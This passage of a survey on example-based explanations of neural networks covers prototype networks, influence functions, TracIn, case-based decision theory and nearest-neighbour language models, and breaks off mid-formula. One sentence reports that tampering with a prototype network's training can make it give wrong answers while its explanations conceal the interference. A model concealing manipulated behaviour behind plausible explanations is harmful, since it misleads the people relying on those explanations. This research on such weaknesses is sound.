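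Hoffmann and colleagues think bad matches are relatively harmless in bird images, since anyone can see that a stomach is not a head. They are more concerned about medical images, where a doctor might hope to learn from the network what a disease looks like and would find a bad match much harder to recognise.

They also tried two remedies. The first, adversarial training, trains the network on images with misleading noise already added. This reduced the share of photographs in which they could move a prototype to 34.0% for ResNet-18 and 27.0% for ResNet-34. However, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% for ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for ResNet-34, so both networks made about twice as many mistakes.

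Compression was much easier to remedy. During training, the researchers compressed each photograph with a probability of one half, so that compression no longer carried any information about the species. The three networks then scored between 74.6% and 77.7% on both kinds of test photograph, and their prototype scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. But developers can only do this for irrelevant features they have already thought of.

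### Birds recognised by pieces of cars

Hoffmann and colleagues altered the photographs. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, altered the prototypes instead. They trained ProtoViT, the transformer-based design whose prototypes consist of several small pieces, to recognise the 200 bird species. Then they searched a collection of car photographs for the closest match to each prototype, put it in the prototype's place, and fine-tuned the weights that turn similarity scores into species. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that were not among the 200. These are the percentages of bird photographs that the networks classified correctly, averaged over five runs:

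| Base network | Original bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

Baniecki and Biecek summarise this as 85% accuracy with car prototypes, which is roughly right for the two larger networks. In those networks, pieces of cars worked practically as well as pieces of unfamiliar birds. If the networks needed prototypes that look like parts of birds, we would expect the bird pieces to work clearly better.

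The resulting explanations are strange. The most important reason for identifying one bird as a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. Blue parts of a lazuli bunting matched blue parts of cars. One prototype seemed to connect black wings with black car doors. Some of these pairs almost make sense, which Baniecki and Biecek warn is part of the problem. People told that two patches are similar will usually find some resemblance, and may then believe the network used it. Baniecki and Biecek point out that people also do this with bird prototypes, where the guess is more likely to go unchallenged.

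One way to understand how a headlight can help to identify a bird is to think of prototypes as landmarks. Someone who knows their distance from enough landmarks can work out where they are, whether the landmarks are churches or petrol stations. Similarly, the scores for 2,000 prototypes locate a photograph in latent space, and the last layer learns which locations belong to which species. A headlight can therefore serve as a prototype if its vector lies in a useful place. On this view, a high similarity means that two vectors are close, but the two patches may have nothing in common that a person could name.

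The experiment means that a network's accuracy is not evidence that its prototypes make sense. It does not show that normally trained prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek deliberately chose pieces of cars whose vectors were close to those of the bird prototypes. When they skipped this matching and had the usual training procedure take its prototypes from cars, accuracy was only 68.6% to 77.1%. They also found that someone who can interfere with a prototype network's training can make it give wrong answers while its explanations hide the interference.

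### Where the evidence is in the picture

Even when the network and the viewer would agree about what is similar, the highlighted rectangle may be in the wrong place. In ProtoPNet's heat map, each of the 49 grid cells represents a square of the photograph 32 pixels wide. But the layers of a convolutional network repeatedly combine information from neighbouring positions, so a cell's final vector can depend on a much larger area than that square.

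Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) use the term spatial misalignment for cases where the score for the highlighted region depends partly on pixels outside it. Some of the score for a patch on a sparrow's head might come from the wing or the branch the bird is sitting on, but the viewer would see only the head. Their paper, *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, proposes ways to measure the misalignment and a method to compensate for it. The problem could be worse in transformers, where every patch's vector depends on the whole image.

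A misplaced rectangle can also make a network look worse than it is. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) found that the patches ProtoPNet and ProtoTree display are imprecise. They used the bird outlines supplied with the standard collection of bird photographs to check whether the highlighted pixels were on the bird or in the background. The patches often made the network seem to rely on the background, but much of this apparent reliance disappeared when the researchers used more faithful methods to trace the score back to the pixels. A developer who trusted the original pictures might delete a good prototype.

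More faithful methods do not solve the problem completely. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) tested prototypical relevance propagation, which works backwards from a score through the network's layers to the pixels that contributed to it. To check the resulting pictures, they drew a box around the most relevant pixels and added noise to everything outside it. If the box contained all the evidence, the match should have kept its score and position. The pictures were most reliable for PIP-Net, while ProtoPNet's prototypes depended on larger areas than the pictures showed.

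### Different decisions with the same explanation

ProtoPNet's explanations can also mislead because they are incomplete. As Turbé and colleagues found, the matches on display often account for less than half of the score. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that two inputs can even have the same explanation and different predictions. They imagine a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. The table shows its weights and its scores for two birds:

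| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score for bird A | Score for bird B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

Multiplying scores by weights gives bird A 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. Bird B gets 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as an emperor. But an explanation that shows only the best match would be the same for both birds, a royal penguin's beak with a score of 8.

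Soria and colleagues propose adding information to an explanation until only one prediction is possible. An abductive latent explanation is a set of conditions on the network's internal representation such that every input that meets them gets the same class. The simplest version lists prototypes from the best match down, so any unlisted prototype can score no higher than the last one listed. After each addition, a program gives every unlisted prototype the permitted score that most helps a rival class, then checks whether the original class still wins.

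For bird A, listing only the royal's beak is not enough to guarantee the answer. The other four scores could be anything from 0 to 8. In the worst case, the three prototypes that favour the emperor would each score 8 and the royal's crest would score 0, so the emperor would win by 216 points to 120. The next prototype on the list is the emperor's neck patch, which scores 3, so no unlisted prototype can score more than 3. The worst case is now 81 points for the emperor and 95 for the royal, so these two prototypes guarantee the answer. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but the viewer still needs to see it because its low score distinguishes this bird from bird B.

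Real networks need much longer lists. Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven collections of images and counted how many prototypes it took, on average, to guarantee a prediction. These are the results for four of them:

| Images | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Pets | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |

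Handwritten digits needed 8.8 prototypes on average, and were the only images with an average below ten. From this, Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which they take to consist of the ten best matches, are misleading. That is probably too strong for cars, because ten prototypes could be enough for many photographs even though the average is 12.3. Their test is also very strict, since it allows any combination of unlisted scores within the limits, including combinations that no real photograph would produce.

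A more elaborate version lists distances between prototypes and individual cells of the grid, and uses geometry to put bounds on the distances it doesn't list. For example, if a cell is 1 away from prototype P, and P is 5 away from prototype Q, the cell must be between 4 and 6 away from Q. On the smallest images, this version needed fewer items than the simple list to guarantee correct predictions. On birds, correct predictions needed an average of 671 pairs of a cell and a prototype, while incorrect ones needed all 98,000 pairs.

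Soria and colleagues admit that people cannot use explanations of this size. They attribute the size to the networks rather than to a fault in their method, and another measurement supports them. In the ProtoPNet that Schlinge and colleagues trained on birds, an average of 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes scored more than a tenth as high as the best match. A short explanation of a decision that depends on so many small contributions cannot be complete. A long explanation may still be a useful warning that the prediction is wrong, since incorrect predictions tend to need longer ones.

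### Bringing prototypes closer to what people see

Some designers have tried to make the network's measure of similarity more like a person's. PIP-Net learns to give the same prototype to two altered versions of one patch, for instance with different colours. This addresses the failure in the JPEG experiment, where two versions of a picture looked the same to people but not to the network. It does less about the opposite failure, where the network matches patches that look different to people, because the training doesn't include which patches a person would consider different. Elhadri and colleagues also object that PIP-Net still doesn't state what its prototypes mean.

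PIP-Net's ability to abstain may also be less reliable than it sounds. Baniecki and Biecek trained versions on skin lesions and bone X-rays, then gave them photographs of birds. The networks treated about 65% of the birds as familiar kinds of image and never abstained, although the design intends them to.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues tried to make the network's notion of similarity easier to see without changing it. A single patch is ambiguous, they argue in *This Looks Like Those* (2023), because a picture of a red throat might stand for the colour, the shape or the texture. Their method, ProtoConcepts, turns each prototype from a point in latent space into a ball. Every vector inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so all the training patches that fall inside it are equally accurate pictures of the prototype. The viewer can compare several of them and work out what they have in common.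 These extra pictures represent the prototype more exactly than ProtoFM's do.

Training has to encourage balls large enough to contain several patches but small enough that the patches have something in common. Afterwards, the researchers delete the empty balls. In one test on birds, a small initial radius left 61 usable prototypes and gave 81.5% accuracy, while a slightly larger one left 188 and gave 85.2%. With a suitable radius, ProtoConcepts is about as accurate as the designs it modifies.

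The additional pictures can correct a natural misreading. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet showed a match between two red throats, which is what a birdwatcher would look for. ProtoConcepts showed several patches, which suggested that its prototype also covered the grey head and the place where the head meets the body.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online. For ten photographs, they showed participants the explanations for the two species that the network ranked highest, without the probabilities, and asked which species the network had predicted. Participants who saw ProtoConcepts explanations were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5% for those who saw ProtoPNet explanations. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and the ProtoPNet group did not do significantly better than guessing.

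This is good evidence that several pictures are better than one, but ten photographs is a small sample, and the ProtoConcepts group was still wrong more than a third of the time. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot provide a verbal description of what a prototype means, so viewers have to infer it. Elhadri and colleagues make the same criticism and mention a newer design, LucidPPN, that identifies the role of colour but leaves shape and texture unexplained.

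Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 measures, 13 of them new, to see which design came closest to the original promise. They built all three on the same base network and trained them on four collections of photographs, one of birds, one of cars and two of animals. PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four, and its matches changed least when the researchers slightly altered the photographs' brightness, colour, sharpness and compression.

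The comparison also casts doubt on ProtoPNet's method for removing background prototypes. The method deleted about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes, but the remaining ones relied on the background about as much as before. The deletions also lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, so some of the deleted prototypes had evidently been contributing to correct answers.

All three designs did poorly on the measure closest to the idea of a prototypical part, which is whether a prototype matches the same part of the bird from one photograph to the next, though PIP-Net did only slightly better than the others. A prototype usually seemed to represent one thing in a single photograph but several things across the test set.

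These results may be somewhat pessimistic. Schlinge and colleagues gave all the networks similar settings to make the comparison fair, and the networks' accuracy on birds and cars was mostly 5 to 10 percentage points lower than originally reported. PIP-Net, for example, had to use a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28. The consistency measure also depends on where the highlighted box is drawn, because it counts the labelled bird parts inside the box. If the box is in the wrong place, a consistent prototype will look inconsistent.

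PIP-Net's designers had reported much better consistency, measured on only the ten training images closest to each prototype. A prototype is likely to look most coherent on those images, and someone choosing pictures to illustrate it would naturally choose them too.

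## Can an ordinary trained network be explained by its training examples?

Most networks have no prototype layer, so explaining their answers by examples requires finding the examples afterwards. Two kinds of training example can serve: those that the network represents similarly to the new input, and those whose removal from the training set would have changed the answer.

The training examples that help a network classify a picture can have little in common with the examples most similar to that picture. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, built two classifiers for dogs and fish and estimated which training pictures had helped each one recognise a particular fish. For a classifier that compared pixels, nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly did harm. For a deep network, some of the most helpful pictures were dogs, which the network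 represented as very different from the fish. A picture of a dog can help a network learn the boundary between dogs and fish without being similar to the fish it classifies.

### Neighbours at every layer

The standard way to find similar examples is to measure distance in the last layer before the output. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search every layer instead. They reason that when a network misclassifies an input, some layer must have moved it away from examples of the right class and towards examples of the wrong one.

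They start with a finished network, run all the training examples through it and record the vectors that each layer produces. For a new input, they find the 75 training examples with the most similar vectors at each layer and look up their labels. Then they count, for every possible label j, how many of these neighbours disagree with it:

nonconformity(x, j) = number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose label is not j

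To judge whether a count is high, they compare it with the counts for several hundred labelled examples that they kept out of training:

p(x, j) = share of these examples whose own nonconformity is at least as high as that of x with label j

The method predicts the label with the highest p, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Suppose a handwritten digit has 300 neighbours across the network's four layers, and 30 of them are not 7s. If 600 of 750 held-out examples have at least 30 disagreeing neighbours, the label 7 gets a credibility of 0.8. If only 15 of the 750 do, it gets 0.02, so the training data hardly support the answer.

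On two datasets of digits and one of traffic signs, the method's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the ordinary network's. Its main advantage was on inputs that belonged to none of the classes. When the researchers gave letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, the network's softmax probability for its top answer averaged 33%, while the method's credibility averaged 6%. When they gave photographs of animals and objects to a network trained on house numbers, the averages were 52% and 15%. When the method disagreed with a test image's label with high credibility, the label was often wrong or the image ambiguous.

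Here the neighbours' labels determine the prediction, so they are a built-in explanation, but of a new classifier that replaces the network's last step. If the original network makes the decision, they are a post-hoc explanation. Papernot and McDaniel use them in this second way for a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a well-known network had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had connected the mistake with his skin colour. The ten nearest training pictures labelled "basketball" showed seven black players and three white ones, with a ball of similar colour in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the network predicted "racket" and the nearest pictures showed white tennis players on green lawns.

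Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the ball, as well as skin colour, contributed to the first answer. The cropping is better evidence for this than the neighbours, because many of the players also had white clothes and raised arms, so the pictures could not show which resemblance mattered. The neighbours also could not have provided evidence against the answer, because the search covered only pictures with the predicted label.

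### Twin systems

A neural network trained on data with named features, such as one that predicts house prices, can be paired with a separate case-based program that uses the same data. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, call this pair a twin system. The network predicts the price, and the program explains the prediction by retrieving similar houses. The designer first works out how much weight the network gives to each feature, then uses those weights in the search so that the program retrieves houses that are similar in the features that most affect the network's predictions.

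One method, which Shin and colleagues in South Korea tested around 1999, sets a feature to zero and measures the average change in the network's prediction over the training data. If zeroing the floor area changes the predicted price ten times as much as zeroing the number of rooms, floor area gets ten times the weight. For the bank whose network relied on postcode, a twin would have given postcode most of the weight, so the examples shown to the applicant would have been other people from her area.

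A single set of weights is still crude, since a network may rely on postcode for some applicants and on debt for others. Poché and colleagues describe a later method by Kenny and Keane, called COLE, that allows for this. It calculates how much each feature contributed to the network's output for each case, giving a list of contributions c(x), and searches for cases with similar lists:

distance(x, x′) = ‖c(x) − c(x′)‖

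Two applicants are then close if the network reached its answers about them in similar ways. This depends on measuring the contributions correctly. Poché and colleagues point out that researchers dispute whether the available measures capture what happens inside a deep network. They add that no definition of similarity has clearly proved better than the others.

Researchers have been slow to adopt twin systems. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 34 papers on true twin systems, which described 21 different systems. In most of the other hybrids they read about, the network supplied features or weights and the case-based program made the prediction. They also complain that researchers had largely ignored whether the retrieved cases help users.

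Even a perfect twin would only find cases the network treats alike. A house the network never saw in training could be just as good an example, so this kind of similarity does not show where the network's behaviour came from.

### What would change without this example?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. Removing each example in turn and retraining would take one complete training run per example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics, avoid this by estimating the effect of each removal from the model already trained.

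Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a measure of how wrong a model with parameters θ is about example z. Training adjusts θ towards the value θ̂ that minimises R(θ), the average loss over all n training examples. The gradient ∇ gives how steeply a quantity rises as each parameter increases. The derivation has five steps.

1. Give example z a small extra weight ε. Training would now minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ), which moves the best parameters by some small amount Δ.
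2. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. The gradient of R was zero at θ̂. After a small move it is roughly HΔ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. Ignoring products of two small quantities leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. The loss on a test example changes by its own gradient multiplied by Δ.
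5. Removing z altogether means taking away its share of the average, so ε = −1/n.

Together these give:

change in test loss when z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The rightmost gradient is the pull of z on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a change in the parameters, which is small if such a change would sharply increase the loss on the other examples. The leftmost gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss. If the result is positive, removing z would make the model worse on the test example, so z was helpful.

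A model with one parameter is enough to see this at work. It has four past cases at positions −1, 1, 2 and 3, with outcomes 1, 0, 1 and 1, and it predicts an outcome by multiplying the position by a slope v. Least squares, which minimises the squared errors, gives v = 4/15. For a new input at position 2, the score is therefore 8/15, or 0.533. The table compares the estimated effect of removing each case with the true effect of removing it and fitting the slope again:

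| Case | Outcome | Estimated change in score | True change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | +0.169 | +0.181 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.036 | +0.038 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.124 | −0.170 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.080 | −0.200 |

(For the score, the last gradient in the formula is the new input's position, 2.) Every estimate has the right sign, but the estimate for the case at 3 is less than half the true value, and the estimates rank the wrong case first. The formula assumes a tiny change, but removing the most extreme of four cases is a large one. With thousands of cases, removing one usually has a much smaller effect.

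A nearest-neighbour search ignores how strongly a training example pushes the model's parameters to change and how much the other examples limit that change. When Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, they found that some of the 7s in the training set made the model less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7, because the model treated them as very different from the test image.

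They also show how this can help a developer. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. Before training, they removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many children. Looking at its parameters did not reveal why, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But for one misjudged child, influence functions ranked the four children in the training data first, with 30 to 40 times the influence of the next patient.

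For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, so nobody calculates it in full. Koh and Liang approximated the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient directly. On a simple digit classifier, their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They then tried a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters. It had not reached a minimum, which breaks the assumptions of the derivation, so they added a constant to the curvature to make the formula usable, a step known as damping. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

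### Representer points and TracIn

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the Hessian by looking only at the network's last layer. This layer multiplies the vector f(x) from the layer before it by a table of weights. Suppose training includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights, and has reached a point where the gradient for these weights is zero. The pull of the penalty and the pull of the examples must then cancel out, which means that the weights are themselves a sum over the training examples. The score of a new input x for a class is therefore a sum as well:

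score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ f(xᵢ)ᵀf(x), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) × (slope of the loss on example i as its own score for the class rises)

Each term multiplies the similarity between a training example and the new input by a weight αᵢ, which measures how strongly the example still influences the score. An example the network already fits almost perfectly has hardly any weight, however similar it is to the new input. Positive terms raise the score and negative terms lower it.

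The negative terms can be more useful than the positive ones. Yeh and colleagues investigated why a network had called an antelope a deer. The training pictures that most lowered the "antelope" score showed antelopes with other animals but were labelled as those other animals, so a search for similar pictures labelled "antelope" could not have found them.

Ordinary networks rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the original outputs. This took less than a minute for one image network, and the retrained network's outputs correlated almost perfectly with the original's. However, the explanation covers only the last layer. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, influence functions take the whole model into account, so they can also reflect an example's effect on how earlier layers represent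 the input.

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, follows the training process itself. Each step of training moves the parameters a short way against the gradient of the loss on an example z. If η is the size of the step, the loss on a test example changes as follows:

fall in test loss ≈ η ∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ)

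If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step that improved the model on z also improved it on the test example. TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used z. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes an ideal form in which each step uses a single example, so the method divides the whole fall in test loss among the training examples. Real training uses many examples per step, and the practical version of TracIn calculates gradients at only a few saved stages of training, which can make it less accurate. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that unusual examples with very large gradients can also seem more influential than they are.

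TracIn measures something slightly different from the influence function. If a bank's data contained the same defaulter twice, TracIn would credit both copies with what the network learned from them. But removing either copy might change very little, because the network would still learn the same thing from the other.

### How reliable the estimates are

Influence functions become less reliable as networks grow. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found their estimates fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the estimates were highly imprecise. Their quality also depended on the training penalty, the design of the network and even the choice of test image. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) explain in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*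 that estimates for groups of examples can also be wrong because removing many examples at once can move the parameters too far for an approximation based on tiny changes.

Defining a correct estimate is harder. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, thought the cause of the failures was still unclear and re-examined the procedures researchers use to check the estimates. Retraining the network without an example is an awkward standard, because training involves chance. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that the same data can produce different networks, depending on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples, so there is a range of answers the network might have given without that example. They propose predicting how the whole range shifts, and found examples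 that changed it drastically without necessarily changing the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer some support for influence functions by deriving them from this view of training as a random process, without Koh and Liang's assumption that the loss is bowl-shaped. This helps explain why the method often works on deep networks, though it does not guarantee a good estimate for any particular example.

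Checking the estimates properly takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing just 50 examples from a small language model's training set of only 1,024 short passages, averaging over 50 random starts. This took 2,550 training runs.

How well an attribution method works also depends on the data. *Integrated Influence* (2025) compared methods on artificial data and found that influence functions did slightly better than TracIn when the data contained little noise. As the noise increased, both fell further behind the paper's new method.

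Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the usual repairs to the formula, such as damping, change what it estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of removing an example. They then tested three approximations on language models and found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or grammatical pattern in question. So an influence score is a reasonable way to choose which examples to inspect, as with the four children, but it is much weaker evidence that the network would have answered differently without a particular example.

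### Dividing a decision among past cases

None of these methods treats past cases quite as the consultant with the loan application does, by asking what happened in each case and how relevant it is now. Case-based decision theory, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1995, describes decisions in this way. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, tried to find the same structure inside trained networks. In their version of the theory, the value of an action a in a new situation x is:

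U(x, a) = Σᵢ ωᵢ(x) rᵢ(a)

Here rᵢ(a) is the return that action a brings in past case i, and ωᵢ(x) is the relevance of that case, which is zero or positive. If lending brought a return of 10 in one case and −20 in another, with relevances of 0.9 and 0.2, the value of lending now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 5.

To get a similar sum from a network, Yan and colleagues take the vector φ(x) from its last hidden layer. They then use least squares to fit a linear model that predicts the return of each action from this vector. Rearranging the solution gives:

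fitted score(x, a) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) rᵢ(a), where αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀG⁻¹φ(x)

G is the sum of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over all the training cases. The coefficient αᵢ(x), which takes the place of relevance, depends on the network's representation of the cases but not on their outcomes.

The model with four cases shows what these coefficients mean. If the latent space has one dimension and φ(x) is just the position, G = 1 + 1 + 4 + 9 = 15. For a new input at 2, each coefficient is the case's position times 2/15:

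| Case | Coefficient | Outcome | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2/15 | 1 | −2/15 |
| 1 | 2/15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4/15 | 1 | 4/15 |
| 3 | 6/15 | 1 | 6/15 |

The contributions add up to 8/15, as before. The case at 2 gets less weight than the case at 3, even though it is identical to the new input. Each coefficient measures how much a case's outcome moves the fitted line at position 2, and cases further from zero move it more because the line has to pass through zero. The case at −1 is on the other side of zero, so a better outcome there tilts the line downwards and lowers the score at 2.

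Negative coefficients cannot be relevances, because in case-based decision theory an earlier success with an action might be irrelevant but can't be a reason against the action. Here the success at −1 lowers the score. Replacing the negative coefficient with zero would remove the contradiction, but it would raise the score from 8/15 to 10/15, so the sum would no longer explain the original score.

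Yan and colleagues examined 250 inputs in a task about bidding in an electricity market and found negative coefficients for every one. On average, 44% of the coefficients were negative. Every input also had at least one negative coefficient in an artificial task whose returns they had generated with case-based decision theory. They accept that the sums remain mathematically correct but that the coefficients do not qualify as relevances.

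The sums also describe the fitted linear model, and the network makes its decisions with its own output layer. Yan and colleagues prove that the two must choose the same action if the fitted model's winner leads by more than twice the largest difference between the two models' scores. They tested this on the bidding task and on two tasks about lending, using real data for the inputs but returns that they constructed themselves:

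| Task | Same decision | Same decision guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bidding | 99.2% | 95.5% |
| Loan approval | 98.3% | 91.9% |
| Credit limits | 95.3% | 79.9% |

The agreement is high, but this is not very surprising because the fitted model largely repeats each network's last step. The networks' output layers were also linear, and training had fitted them to the same returns by minimising squared error. A network trained in another way might agree with the fitted model less often. Agreement on the action also does not imply agreement on the cases. On the bidding task, the network and a separate rule based on the 50 most similar cases chose the same action for 95.9% of inputs, but their scores for the most aggressive bid had a correlation of only 0.112.

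In the artificial task, Yan and colleagues could compare each case's contribution with a reference value, calculated from the case's similarity to the new input and its returns. The correlation was 0.600 for their method and close to zero for simplified versions of influence functions and representer points. This comparison favours their method, because the reference has the same form as their sums. The researchers acknowledge that the other methods were designed to measure the effects of training.

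A short list of cases can also mislead. For one bidding decision, Yan and colleagues list the three cases that most support the chosen bid over the runner-up and the three that most oppose it. Together the six favour the runner-up by 0.70. The chosen bid wins by 7.99 only because thousands of other cases, each contributing a little, favour it by 8.70.

The contributions also don't show which cases changed the decision. In the small model, the case at 1 contributes nothing, but removing it and refitting would raise the score by 0.038. On their artificial task, Yan and colleagues removed the ten cases that most supported each decision and refitted the linear model. The winning action's lead shrank by about 0.2% on average, which they could not distinguish from the effect of removing ten cases at random.

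## Can a language model show which examples lie behind its answer?

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a vast collection of text, and much of what it writes therefore has some precedent there. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to approve a loan might reasonably want to know which precedents influenced the answer.

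A system can look up stored passages while it is answering and use them to choose its words, which makes the passages part of the calculation. Alternatively, a separate method can estimate which training text lies behind a finished answer. The model can also write, as part of its answer, which past case the new one resembles, but this statement is generated text too and may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

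### Looking up the next word

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) noted in *Generalization through Memorization* that English speakers know "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" lead to the same next words, even if they don't know what those words are. The researchers suspected that a language model, too, is better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting what follows them. Their nearest-neighbour language model takes advantage of this.

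Nearest-neighbour language models start with a trained model and leave it unchanged. The system runs the model over a collection of text, which can be the model's own training data. For every token, it stores the vector f(c) that the model computes for the preceding text c, together with the token itself. These pairs make up the datastore, and each one is a case with the context as the situation and the next token as the outcome.

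To continue a new text x, the system finds the 1,024 stored contexts whose vectors are closest to f(x). A neighbour at squared distance d gets a weight of e^(−d). The system adds up the weights of all neighbours that have the same next word y, then scales the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives a probability p_kNN for each word, which the system mixes with the original model's probability p_LM:

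p(y|x) = λ p_kNN(y|x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y|x)

In an invented example, the text so far is "Charles Dickens was born in". The model alone gives "London" a probability of 0.5 and "Portsmouth", the right answer, 0.1. The system retrieves only three neighbours:

| Stored context | Next word | Squared distance | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dickens, a native of" | Portsmouth | 1 | 0.576 |
| "The novelist was born in" | Portsmouth | 2 | 0.212 |
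| "Dickens spent much of his life in" | London | 2 | 0.212 |

The neighbours favour Portsmouth by 0.788 to 0.212. Whether they prevail depends on λ:

- With λ = 0.25, Portsmouth gets 0.25 × 0.788 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.272 and London gets 0.428.
- With λ = 0.65, Portsmouth gets 0.65 × 0.788 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.547 and London gets 0.313.

Khandelwal and colleagues found that the lower value of λ worked best when the model's training text, the datastore and the test text all came from Wikipedia. The higher value worked best when a model trained on Wikipedia used a datastore of books to predict text from books.

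Testing whether a passage mattered is easy because it requires no retraining. Deleting the nearest passage in the example, "Dickens, a native of", without replacing it leaves the other two with equal weight. With λ at 0.65, Portsmouth then falls to 0.36 and London becomes the top answer at 0.5, so the deleted passage decided the original answer.

The retrieved passages are only part of the reason for a prediction. The original model contributes to every prediction, and with λ at 0.25 it has three quarters of the weight. It also supplies the vectors that determine which passages count as near. If the datastore consists of the model's own training text, deleting a passage from it does not undo what the model learned from that passage. Some of the improvement over the original model also does not depend on retrieval, since *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) recovered 55%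 of it without retrieving anything.

The improvement was large at the time. On a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, look-up reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, from 18.65 to 16.12. A model trained on 100 million tokens, with look-up in a datastore of about 3 billion tokens, reached 13.73, which was better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion without look-up. Look-up helped most with names, facts and sentences that nearly repeated a stored one.

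Predicting the next word better did not make the models better at reasoning. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) tested the approach on 22 datasets and found that it could help with tasks that depend on memory but did poorly on those that require reasoning. Even correct answers were often due to spurious correlations. The datastores held at most 610 million tokens, though, and larger ones might do better.

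### Agents that remember past cases

Many systems now retrieve whole documents and put them into the model's prompt instead of adjusting the probability of each word. This lets the model use a passage more flexibly, but no formula gives the passage's share of the answer. To find out whether the passage affected the answer, someone has to run the model again without it.

Some agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, retrieve their own past experience in this way. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls records of past events stored with little processing case-based memory. One programming system retrieves old code to adapt, and a financial one records its past actions with their profits and losses.

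*Memento* (2025) follows the old cycle of retrieving, reusing, revising and retaining quite closely. Each case consists of a situation, the action the agent took and the reward it received. The language model stays fixed, and the agent improves by adding cases and learning which ones to retrieve. In situation s, with memory M, the probability of action a is:

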